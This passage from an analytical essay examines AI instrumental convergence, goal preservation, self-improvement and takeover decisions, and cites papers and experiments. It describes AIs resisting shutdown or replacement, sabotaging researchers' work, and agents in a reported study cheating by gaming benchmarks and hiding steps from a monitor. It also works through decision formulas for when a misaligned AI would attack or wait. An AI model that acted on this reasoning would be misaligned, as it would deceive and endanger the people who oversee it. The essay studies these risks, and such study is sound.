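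The robot also has a reason to protect its goal, since a change that made it prefer checkers would mean it played less chess. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to write their goals down precisely, as a *utility function*, which gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Someone with inconsistent preferences, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, will keep paying for the next journey and be back at the start after every third one. An AI that examined its own design would find such faults and remove them. It would then leave its utility function alone because, as *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states, an agent that cares only about maximising a function never takes an action that it foresees would alter that function.

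Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, as when an AI wants the function stored inside it to have the value zero. The function might take up so much memory that the AI deletes parts it doesn't expect to need. Or an AI might add a desire for revenge, even when taking it would harm the AI, and show this to rivals to deter attacks. He thought the first two unlikely in practice.

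Nick Bostrom turned the list into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), concluding that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these goals. According to *Instrumental succession*, he avoided the word "drive" partly because critics thought it implied human-like desire. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the goals he proposed as survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even an AI that only calculated digits of π could use unlimited computing hardware, though whether it would remove people to get that hardware is a separate question.

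### From useful to wanted

Several philosophers think the thesis needs more support for its step from "this would help" to "the agent will probably do it". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent can have many goals, and that what serves one of them may not serve them as a whole. For example, staying switched on would help a delivery robot deliver parcels, but if the robot cares more about obeying its owner, it will let the owner switch it off.

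Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to ask what agents with randomly selected desires would do. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found biases towards certain choices but no guarantees. The biases include keeping one's present desires and choosing whatever leaves more choices open later. Sharadin (2024) is more dismissive, arguing that existing philosophical accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal undermine the frightening conclusions people draw from the instrumental convergence thesis.

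These criticisms affect some of Omohundro's drives more than others. *The Veto Variable* argues that the case for survival doesn't depend on convergence, because if a goal takes a week of continuous operation, shutting the agent down on Wednesday leaves the goal less complete. Self-improvement doesn't always help with a goal, because it takes time and resources that the agent could spend on the goal itself. A chess robot with one game to play this afternoon should probably play it without trying to improve itself first. Large, open-ended goals favour self-improvement most, and an AI that companies train to finish short tasks might not have any such goals.

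### Is there a reason to keep one's goals?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument for protecting one's goals. The convergence thesis relies only on *means-rationality*, or taking suitable means to one's ends, and not on *ends-rationality*, or choosing one's ends for good reasons. An agent is means-irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means that the goal requires. But an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it when the failure occurs, so they conclude that means-rationality never forbids abandoning a goal.

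In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replied with a case adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. Leaving the wall half-finished on the second day isn't irrational, because she no longer wants it blue. The critic says she was irrational on the first day, when she still wanted the wall blue and declined to do something she knew was necessary.

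Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself of a means one will need, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because someone who drops a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. The critic replied that not taking the necessary means is itself irrational, whether or not one ends up failing at something one still wants. That seems right for any agent that cares about the outcome. Another participant suspected that Southan and colleagues were describing a goal without the desire that normally comes with it.

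One can avoid the argument over the word "irrational" by asking how an AI scores its plans. The discussion mentions two formulas:

$$\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$. The first formula scores every future state by the goals the AI has now, at time $t_0$. The second scores each state by the goals the AI will have at that time. Suppose a robot can make either 10 paper clips or 50 cakes a day. It wants paper clips today and is considering a change that would make it want cakes tomorrow.

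| How the robot scores two days' work | If it keeps its goal | If it switches to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Today's output only | 10 | 10 |
| Both days, by today's goal | 20 | 10 |
| Each day, by that day's goal | 20 | 60 |

Suppose a robot can switch to an easier goal tomorrow. If it considers only today's results, it has no preference about switching. If it scores both days by today's goal, it will refuse. If it scores each day by the goal it has that day, it will switch, and it would prefer an even easier goal, so it might end up with a goal that is already met.

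Southan concedes in the discussion that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and that an AI might keep its goals for reasons outside the convergence thesis. The paper doesn't predict what AIs will do. One participant expected developers to build AIs of the second kind in the table, because people are roughly like that, current AIs seem a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that aren't. Southan found this plausible but said it assumes more than Omohundro or Bostrom wanted to. The participant's argument makes goal preservation a prediction about how developers will train AI, and experiments can test that prediction.

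### Why a successor might be dangerous to its maker

If AIs do protect their goals, they have a reason not to build a more capable system that might work against those goals. The law professor Peter Salib makes this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He assumes the usual case for fearing advanced AI is right and applies it to an AI considering its own successor. When he writes of an AI's fears, he means only that it would act as if it had them.

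Salib starts from a well-known parable in which a factory owner tells a powerful AI to maximise paper-clip production, and it hollows out the planet for metal. In his version, the paper-clip AI builds an even more powerful AI to collect the world's steel. The steel AI starts dismantling the computers that the paper-clip AI runs on. When the paper-clip AI tries to switch it off, the steel AI destroys its maker so that it can keep collecting steel.

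An AI could try to avoid conflict with its successor by giving it the same goal, but this fails if the goal is "maximise the paper clips that *I* make". Each AI would count only its own paper clips, so the two would compete for metal, which the successor is better at getting. The conflict disappears if both AIs value every paper clip in the world equally.

Salib then supposes that the two systems share a single *objective function*, the rule that scores an AI during training, stored in one place and rewarding both. They could still want different things because of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI may learn to pursue something that went along with reward in training instead of what the designers were rewarding. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so it learned to pick up every key. When the researchers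 gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

In the same way, the first AI may have learned to love bending wire because bending wire produced paper clips in training. A successor trained on the same objective function might discover that casting metal in moulds is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but for the first AI this would be a disaster, because casting diverts metal from bending. The first AI can't easily copy its love of bending into the successor, because that preference is spread across billions of numbers in its network, which neither people nor AIs can yet read well enough to copy it.

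An AI could avoid new training by making exact copies of itself. Salib replies that large groups often behave in ways their members didn't intend, as governments and companies do. Anthropic has since found something similar in teams of AI agents, whose solutions were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. Salib also expects copies to compete, because an objective function usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself. This second reply is weaker because, when the AI is the only one making paper clips in training, "more paper clips" and "more paper clips made by me" earn the same reward, so it could learn either goal.

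Faster hardware is the safest improvement on Salib's list, since it doesn't change the AI's software. Salib thinks even faster hardware could change what the AI wants, much as a human mind running at enormous speed would soon stop resembling the person it came from. Building it might also require a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

The economist Joshua Gans made a related argument earlier, in a formal economic model. Salib identifies two strong assumptions in it. Gans's AI can improve itself only by creating narrower models that specialise in accumulating power, and it can't solve the *alignment problem*, which here means making those models share its goals. These assumptions nearly guarantee Gans's result, because the AI can improve only by building something that seeks power and that it can't control. A review of the year's AI safety papers in 2017 called both assumptions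 highly debatable. Salib drops the first and replaces the second with a claim about timing.

### The order in which abilities arrive

Salib argues that an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to see the danger in doing so, and to align the improved version with its own goals. He sets out the six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's initial rating of the danger to people |
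|---|---|---|
| Improve, see danger, align | Improves at first, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see danger | Improves without pausing | High |
| See danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See danger, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align, see danger, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see danger | Improves as soon as it can | High |

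Salib's ratings aren't quite consistent. An AI holds back only if it can see the danger but can't yet prevent it. In both the fourth and fifth orders, the AI can already align a successor by the time it learns to build one, so it has no reason to wait. Yet Salib calls one order safe and the other dangerous. Later in the paper, he groups the fourth order with the fifth and sixth.

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because in it AIs gain the easiest ability first and the hardest last. Most people can understand why a powerful AI with different goals would be dangerous, few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. In 2024 he found that GPT-4 could explain the danger, including the danger to AIs from other AIs, but wasn't yet very good at machine-learning research. He therefore predicted that progress would plateau for a time around the human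 level, "at least if AIs have their way".

If alignment turned out to be easier than improvement, AIs would improve themselves without delay. Salib finds this less alarming than it sounds because people can already improve AI. If alignment were even easier, they should solve it soon and could align AIs with human interests. But alignment might be easier for an AI than for its developers. An AI could use thousands of copies of itself to judge a successor's decisions, while people have to rely on a limited number of human reviewers or trust the AI. It might therefore learn to align successors with its own interests before people learned to align them with human interests.

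### Competition and collective restraint

An AI that feared its successor might still build one if it expected a rival to go ahead anyway. Salib thinks AIs could coordinate to hold back more easily than people can, because only a few might be able to improve AI, they might show one another their code, and exact copies could predict each other's choices.

Whether the two sides can cooperate depends on what kind of contest they are in. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so they need some way to enforce a promise to hold back. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare, and the one who stays then gets nothing. Both prefer the stag, so they will stay if they trust each other. Salib suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt, because everybody would rather that nobody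 built an uncontrollable AI.

But two AIs that could read each other's code well enough to trust it would have much of what they needed to check a successor's goals, and so less reason to avoid improving themselves. Salib acknowledges that reading another AI's code may be hard. It is easier for exact copies than for AIs from rival companies.

The AIs would also have to stop people from building the next system. Salib suggests they might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware or mislead them with false results. Existing AIs have an extra motive, since companies usually stop running old models when they have better ones. This sabotage might prevent a superintelligence, but AIs capable of deceiving their developers and blocking their plans would already be dangerous, whether or not they wanted to improve themselves.

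### Successors in small steps

Salib's examples involve a large jump from one AI to another, but an AI could instead make small changes, checking that its goals had survived each one before making the next. Each step would be less dangerous, but errors could add up. If each change had a 99% chance of leaving the goals intact, they would survive ten changes about 90% of the time and a hundred changes only about 37% of the time. Omohundro similarly warned that an improvement that "subtly changes" an AI's goals could ruin its whole future, judged by its current goals.

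AI companies might follow much the same procedure to keep successors aligned with people. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the present system Agent N and its successor Agent N+1. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, Agent N+1 helps align Agent N+2. The hope is that each agent can align the next if the gap in capability between them stays small.

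Bowkis and colleagues think this could fail even if Agent N is honest. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they have to judge its goals from indirect tests. People are systematically bad at some of those judgements, and an AI trained on human approval learns to produce work that looks right to people. Its remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. If a hundred copies of Agent N agree that Agent N+1 is safe, they may all be making the same mistake, because they share the same training.

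An AI that wanted to pass on its own goals would face much of this difficulty too. It could ask its copies whether a successor's choices looked right, but it would rely on their answers in situations no test had covered. It also might not know exactly what its goals were.

### Can AI align another AI?

The third ability on Salib's list is no longer purely hypothetical. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with users' false beliefs (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). These other models were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

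For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

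$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}.$$

A model that went from 60% to 90% would therefore score 0.75. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so they couldn't make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing very well on another. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one benchmark from the agents.

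The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on the hidden benchmarks, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

That comparison is biased toward the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method but couldn't test it and try again, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. Their trial of human guidance is more informative. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent also costs about $4 an hour,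 compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers received, so a company can afford many attempts.

Chen and colleagues also monitored 1,601 of the agents' working sessions and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the monitor. Developers have good reason to check the rest of an AI's work if it cheats on a test of whether it can make another model honest.

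The study shows that AI can find ways to change another model's behaviour when people have defined the behaviour and can measure it. Salib's third ability is more demanding because an AI would have to give its own goals to a successor at least as capable as itself, and those goals would have to hold up where nobody was measuring. The models in the main experiment were far weaker than the agents that trained them. In an early extension, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. Its alignment scores came close to those of the version Anthropic released, though only on the same ten problems.

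Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the April experiment described earlier, is closer to Salib's case because it studied weak models supervising stronger ones, though its method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Neither experiment shows that an AI can pass its goals on to a more capable successor, but both make Salib's long pause less likely. Agents are already useful for some alignment research, so the second and third abilities may arrive close together.

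### Who wants the successor?

Salib's argument concerns an AI that decides for itself whether to improve, but at present developers make that decision. Claude speeds up training code because Anthropic gives it the task, and Anthropic can build a successor whether or not any Claude model wants one. Salib accepts that people could push AI past the human level themselves, or do it using systems with no awareness of their own goals. In either case, the loop could run without any AI seeing a reason to improve itself or to stop.

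An AI that objected to improving itself could refuse openly, but its developers could retrain it or use another model. It could also try to sabotage the work unnoticed, as Salib describes. Either response would slow self-improvement only if the AI did work that its developers couldn't easily replace. Salib's argument is therefore better evidence against an AI secretly improving itself without its developers' help than against self-improvement inside an AI company.

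An AI's aims will matter more as developers hand over more decisions. Bowkis and colleagues describe a later stage at which AI agents choose research directions and increasingly write the safety assessments, while people act rather like a body that funds research and reviews the results. A misaligned AI in that position could do the work its developers asked for while quietly training its successor to share its own goals, so it wouldn't have to choose between refusing to build a successor and building one that might turn against it.

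## How would an AI work out whether people are worth keeping?

Suppose a company has unknowingly trained a misaligned AI that can plan years ahead. The AI could plan to work alongside people, or to lock them out of its computers, take their resources or kill them. It would choose by estimating how well each plan serves its goals.

### Five ways people can matter

Take the AI from the last section that only wants to calculate digits of π. People matter to it in four ways:

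- *As workers*, they mine metals, make its chips and repair the power lines.
- *As a source of information*, they know things that nobody has written down, such as why a particular factory keeps producing faulty chips.
- *As a threat*, they can switch it off, retrain it or build a rival with different goals.
- *As users of land and energy*, they grow food in sunny places where it could put solar panels.

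An AI could also value people for their own sake, as a final goal, which the π calculator doesn't.

The other four reasons are instrumental, and they all change with circumstances. Better robots make human workers less useful, and an expert has less to teach an AI that has already questioned her for a month. The threat of punishment gives an AI a reason to behave, but also a reason to get rid of the people who can punish it if it ever safely could. Only an AI that valued people for their own sake would have a reason to keep them in all circumstances, and that reason would last only as long as its goals stayed the same.

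### When would it act?

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of an AI attacking people depends mainly on how much it expects to get from cooperating, compared with what it would get from a successful attack and from a failed one. One can write this as an inequality. The AI acts against people if

$$pW + (1-p)L > C,$$

where $p$ is its chance of success, $W$ is the value to it of winning, $L$ is the value of losing and $C$ is the value of cooperating. Solving for $p$ gives the lowest chance of success at which acting is worthwhile:

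$$p > \frac{C-L}{W-L}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI values winning at 100, losing at 0 and cooperating at 60. It would then try to win only if it thought its chance of success was above 60%. If it put that chance at 50%, it would cooperate, even though it would much prefer to win.

Failure could be worse for the AI than being switched off. If people would retrain the AI to work against its old goal after a failed attack, $L$ might be −50. The threshold would then rise to $110/150$, or about 73%.

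Omohundro's argument about AI drives is most alarming when $p$, the AI's chance of winning, is close to 1. An AI that is certain to win attacks whenever winning is worth even slightly more than cooperating. Shulman pointed out that an AI that might win but isn't confident of it is less dangerous, because its attack is less likely to succeed and it has less reason to attack.

### How self-improvement changes the sum

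Recursive self-improvement would probably raise $p$, since an AI that is better at research may also be better at breaking into computers, persuading people or designing weapons. It would also make people's work less important to the AI. Suppose that 35 of the 60 points for cooperating come from work that people do for the AI, and 25 from what they let it do by itself. After several rounds of self-improvement, the AI could do far more with a world it had to itself, while human workers could do no more for it than before. If winning still counts as 100, their work might now be worth only 10, and the value of cooperating would fall from 60 to 35.

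| | Chance of success | Value of acting | Value of cooperating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-improvement | 30% | 30 | 60 | Cooperate |
| Better at winning, needs people as much | 50% | 50 | 60 | Cooperate |
| No better at winning, needs people less | 30% | 30 | 35 | Cooperate |
| Better at winning and needs people less | 50% | 50 | 35 | Act |

In this example, the decision reverses only if both changes happen. A developer who monitored only one of them, such as the AI's ability to attack computer networks, could fail to notice when the AI stopped being safe.

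The AI also has to consider how long cooperation would last. If it expects a 50% chance that its developers will soon replace it with a successor that has different goals, and would get nothing after that, the original 60 points are worth only 30. A 31% chance of success would then be enough. A faster loop brings the replacement sooner, so each AI has less to gain by cooperating. This wouldn't apply to an AI that expected its successor to share its goal.

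None of this is inevitable, because people can offer more. If AI makes the world much richer, people could let the AI use some of the new wealth, which would raise $C$ again. Shulman suggested that people might credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force.

### Cheap goals and small payments

Shulman also suggested building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources. An AI that wanted only the first trillion digits of π could have them without taking over anything. If cooperating gave it 99 points out of 100 and a failed takeover gave it none, it would need a better than 99% chance of success before it tried to take over.

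People can get a similar result with an AI that wants unlimited resources, provided each extra unit matters less to it than the last. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) compares two AIs that want to make paper clips and each think they have a 50% chance of taking over the universe. One is *risk-neutral*, so twice the resources are worth twice as much to it. To keep it from rebelling, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. It probably wouldn't believe such an offer, and with half the universe it might soon be able to seize the rest.

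The other AI is *risk-averse*. It would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Forethought gives it the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w},$$

where $w$ is its wealth in dollars. Its utility starts at 0 and gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it, so a universe is worth hardly more to it than a few thousand dollars. A 50% chance of the universe therefore has a value of about 0.5. Suppose the AI believes there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $x$ dollars. It will cooperate if

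$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5,$$

which requires about $394. If it discounts future payments at 10% a year, that comes to roughly ten cents a day.

If people offer a high enough payment, this AI will cooperate whenever it thinks they are more likely to pay than it is to win. Its trust in them therefore matters more than the size of the offer. Forethought argues that AI companies could build this trust by reliably paying small sums for a long time.

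An AI can also be too risk-averse. It might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a larger but less certain wage. But an AI 10,000 times less risk-averse than Forethought's example would need to be paid about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which a company might gladly pay for a superintelligent worker.

This approach has two weaknesses. It fails once an AI is nearly certain of winning, because people can't make their promise more reliable than that. Forethought accepts this and sees the payments as a way to make deals with earlier systems, which might reveal their misalignment or help to align later ones in return. Developers would also have to succeed in making an AI risk-averse when they had already failed to give it the right goals. Forethought replies that risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately.

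That may be true for small gambles, but developers can't offer an AI a real choice between a salary and the universe. The less risk-averse AI above is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, so a test with such sums would barely distinguish it from a risk-neutral AI. Yet it would accept $1,000 a day to leave the universe alone, while a risk-neutral AI would demand more than half the universe.

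### Waiting

An AI deciding whether to attack can cooperate now and reconsider later. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success this year, but the AI expects a 90% chance next year because it is still improving. There is also a 30% chance that its developers will replace it before then. If winning is worth 100 and losing or being replaced is worth nothing, waiting is worth $0.7 \times 90 = 63$ and attacking now is worth 50, so the AI waits. If the chance of replacement is 50%, waiting is worth only 45, so the AI attacks now.

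Frequently replacing models removes some AIs before they become strong enough to win, but it also gives each one a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success. Early attempts are easier to defeat, and they would warn people that something was wrong. An AI that waits gives no such warning, since until it acts it may behave exactly like one that intends to cooperate forever.

Uncertainty also favours waiting. According to Forethought, an AI may suspect that an apparent chance to take over is a test, or that monitors are watching. Either suspicion lowers its estimate of $p$. An AI that doesn't know what it will need in ten years also has a reason to avoid irreversible actions such as killing human experts. It couldn't bring them back if it turned out to need them, while waiting would let it decide later.

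### What happens to people after it wins

An AI could take control without killing everyone. It would then have to decide whether to keep the people it controlled, who by that point would pose little threat to it. It would weigh whatever use they still had, and any concern it felt for them, against the land and energy they took up.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of this second choice. The model's universe consists of separate regions. An AI assigns a value to the final state of each region and tries to maximize the total. It can use resources from one region in another. Some actions eventually yield more resources than they use, as when a solar panel produces more energy than was used to make it. The paper calls a strategy built from such actions a "cheap lunch".

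Suppose the AI doesn't care at all what happens in the region where people live. If a cheap lunch there would supply resources that let it do better elsewhere, every best strategy takes resources from the people's region. An AI that cares slightly may do the same. Let $\Delta u$ be the difference between the best and worst things that could happen in that region, by the AI's own values. Every best strategy takes resources from it if

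$$\text{extra value those resources produce elsewhere} > \Delta u.$$

For example, suppose the AI can score 1,000 points elsewhere without the resources in the people's region and 1,050 with them. If the state of that region can change its score by at most 20 points, the AI will take resources from there. If the region can change its score by 80 points, the theorem no longer applies, and the AI might leave people alone. So slight concern may not protect people, but it could if the resources they use are worth little to the AI.

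Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The AI tries to get as many 1s as possible, and gives each region a weight. It can burn a digit for one unit of energy, which ruins that digit permanently, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it gives the people's region no weight and there are enough 0s to change in other regions, it burns every digit in the people's region, or all but one. If it gives the people's region a high weight, it fills much of it with 1s and burns the rest. Either way, it doesn't leave the region as people would have wanted.

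This complicates the fifth way people can matter. An AI might value people for their own sake but prefer them in a state they would hate, as someone fond of tigers may keep one in a cage. People would be safe with such an AI only if it cared about what they want, not just whether they exist.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI could use Earth's resources as well as the much larger supply of energy in space. Each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, enough to run a 100-watt bulb for over a day, and holds about ten times that amount in plants and other living matter. Anyone claiming that an AI would leave Earth alone would have to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking these resources. By the same reasoning, the AI would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than it would from force.

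The model assumes that the AI finds the best possible strategy, and it leaves out the chance that an attack fails. It is therefore a better fit for an AI that has already won than for one still deciding whether to fight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real AI would have to rely on approximations, and that their model handles competition between powerful agents only crudely.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result for indifferent AIs plausible but unsurprising. He gives the example of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds every morning. His more important criticism is that the theorem about AIs that care slightly about people doesn't determine how much they would take. In the model, putting solar panels on a few roofs would count as taking resources. Most governments move resources from one region to another without destroying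 either. Predicting a catastrophe would require a reason to expect the AI to take so much that people could never recover.

Thorstad also notes that the weights in the toy world come from outside the model, presumably from the AI's designers, who could give the people's region a very large weight. They could also have the AI estimate the probability $\gamma$ that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's value by $\gamma$ or $\gamma^2$. If $\gamma = 0.1$, multiplying by $\gamma^2$ would reduce an action's value from 100 points to 1.

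These proposals would work if designers could write down an AI's values and have it adopt them. Nobody can yet do that with a neural network, and the AI in this scenario has learned goals its developers didn't choose. But Thorstad is right that the theorem provides no evidence about which goals an AI will learn. The theorem describes what a very powerful AI would do if it cared little about people, and we need other evidence to judge whether it would care.

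### An AI that wants correction

People are more useful as a source of information if the AI isn't sure what it should be trying to achieve. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what a particular person would like but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can switch itself off, or it can carry out its plan immediately, which in practice means disabling its off switch. It can also tell her the plan and wait for her to let it continue or switch it off.

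Suppose the robot is about to throw out a woman's box of old papers. There is an 80% chance that they are rubbish, and throwing them out would be worth 10 to her. There is a 20% chance that they are her late mother's letters, and losing them would be worth −20. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. If it asks first, she stops it when the box holds the letters, so the expected value is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$. The robot does better by leaving her in control, even though it is trying only to get the best result.

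Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the person always makes the right choice. Let $U$ be the plan's value to her, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over what the robot thinks possible. Switching the robot off is worth 0, so waiting for her decision is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. This is never less than $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$, the best the robot can do by itself. Waiting is worth strictly more if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

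The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. People also make mistakes, so the next table includes an owner who chooses wrongly one time in twenty.

| Chance that the box holds the letters | Act at once | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 2% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| 0.2% | 9.94 | 9.98 | 9.5 |

Once the chance that the papers are letters falls to 2%, the robot does slightly better by ignoring a fallible owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that ignoring a person is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

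They also derive a formula for the advantage of waiting, $\Delta$, if the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{correction}).$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ measures how much more likely the person is to allow a plan if it is slightly better for her. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person responds well to the plan's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. As the robot learns, $\sigma^2$ falls and the first term usually shrinks, while an error-prone person keeps interrupting good plans. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and allows any pattern of human error. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

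So an AI might accept correction while it was learning and stop when it thought it had learned enough. AI safety researchers call this the *problem of fully updated deference*, the title of an Arbital entry that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites. The AI might also stop accepting correction earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there were other sources, such as the box that the robot in the example could open, it might disable the switch, learn from those and then decide for itself.

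This would do little harm if the AI had learned the right thing. A robot that knew the papers were rubbish could safely throw them out. The danger is an AI that is confident in a false conclusion after considering all the evidence it can get. It would have the least reason to leave its off switch working just when people most needed it. Designers could keep the AI permanently less certain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

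The game also assumes that the robot wants what its owner wants. An AI that only wanted paper clips would learn nothing about its own goal from the owner's decisions, however uncertain it was about other things. The off-switch game is therefore a proposal for building AIs that would value human correction, and it gives no reason to expect an AI with some other goal to value it.

### Do most goals favour taking power?

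The value of winning, $W$, depends on the AI's goals. Some researchers have tried to prove the instrumental convergence thesis for power.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an AI moves between states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. The paper defines the power of a state as how well the AI could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. For example, if each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an AI stuck in one state forever gets an average reward of 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, the average is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4.

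Turner and colleagues then ask how often the more powerful option is the best one. Suppose an AI can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in any of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. Shutting down gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is better in the other 18, or 75%. If staying on gave the AI 999 states to choose from, it would be better in 99.9% of cases. "Most" goals here means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states.

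They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player, after removing the normal scoring. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive lets the player reach thousands of others. For most ways of assigning rewards, an AI trying to maximize its long-run average reward should avoid dying immediately.

The same reasoning can favour leaving things alone. Turner and colleagues expect a robot crossing a room to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave it fewer options. An AI that killed everyone would also lose every option that required living people. But people, unlike vases, can take options away from an AI, so the theorems don't settle whether it would have more options with people or without them. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when a power-seeking AI would disempower others.

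They proved their results only for AIs that act perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained AIs will tend to seek power for most reward functions, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. The key-collecting AI described earlier did not meet that condition, because it had learned to pursue something else.

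In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that power can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. The same distinction applies to the inequality at the start of this section, where a high $W$ is a reason to act only if $p$ is high enough and cooperating isn't nearly as good.

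Gallow also models random goals differently. In Turner's model, an AI cares only about which states it ends up in, while Gallow's AI can care about anything, including how it got there. For example, it might want to calculate digits of π and also dislike pausing to overthrow humanity. If its desires are random in this wider sense, then given two actions with different expected consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose actions with more predictable results. In Gallow's illustration, the chances for three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%.

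The bias towards having more choices later, mentioned in the last section, resembles Turner's result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a preference for survival, resources or power. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

No company chooses an AI's goals by shuffling rewards or picking desires at random, so neither model gives a realistic probability that an AI would seek power. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Gallow thinks an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have an arbitrary desire. He assumes random desires mainly to test whether the argument for catastrophe would work even then.

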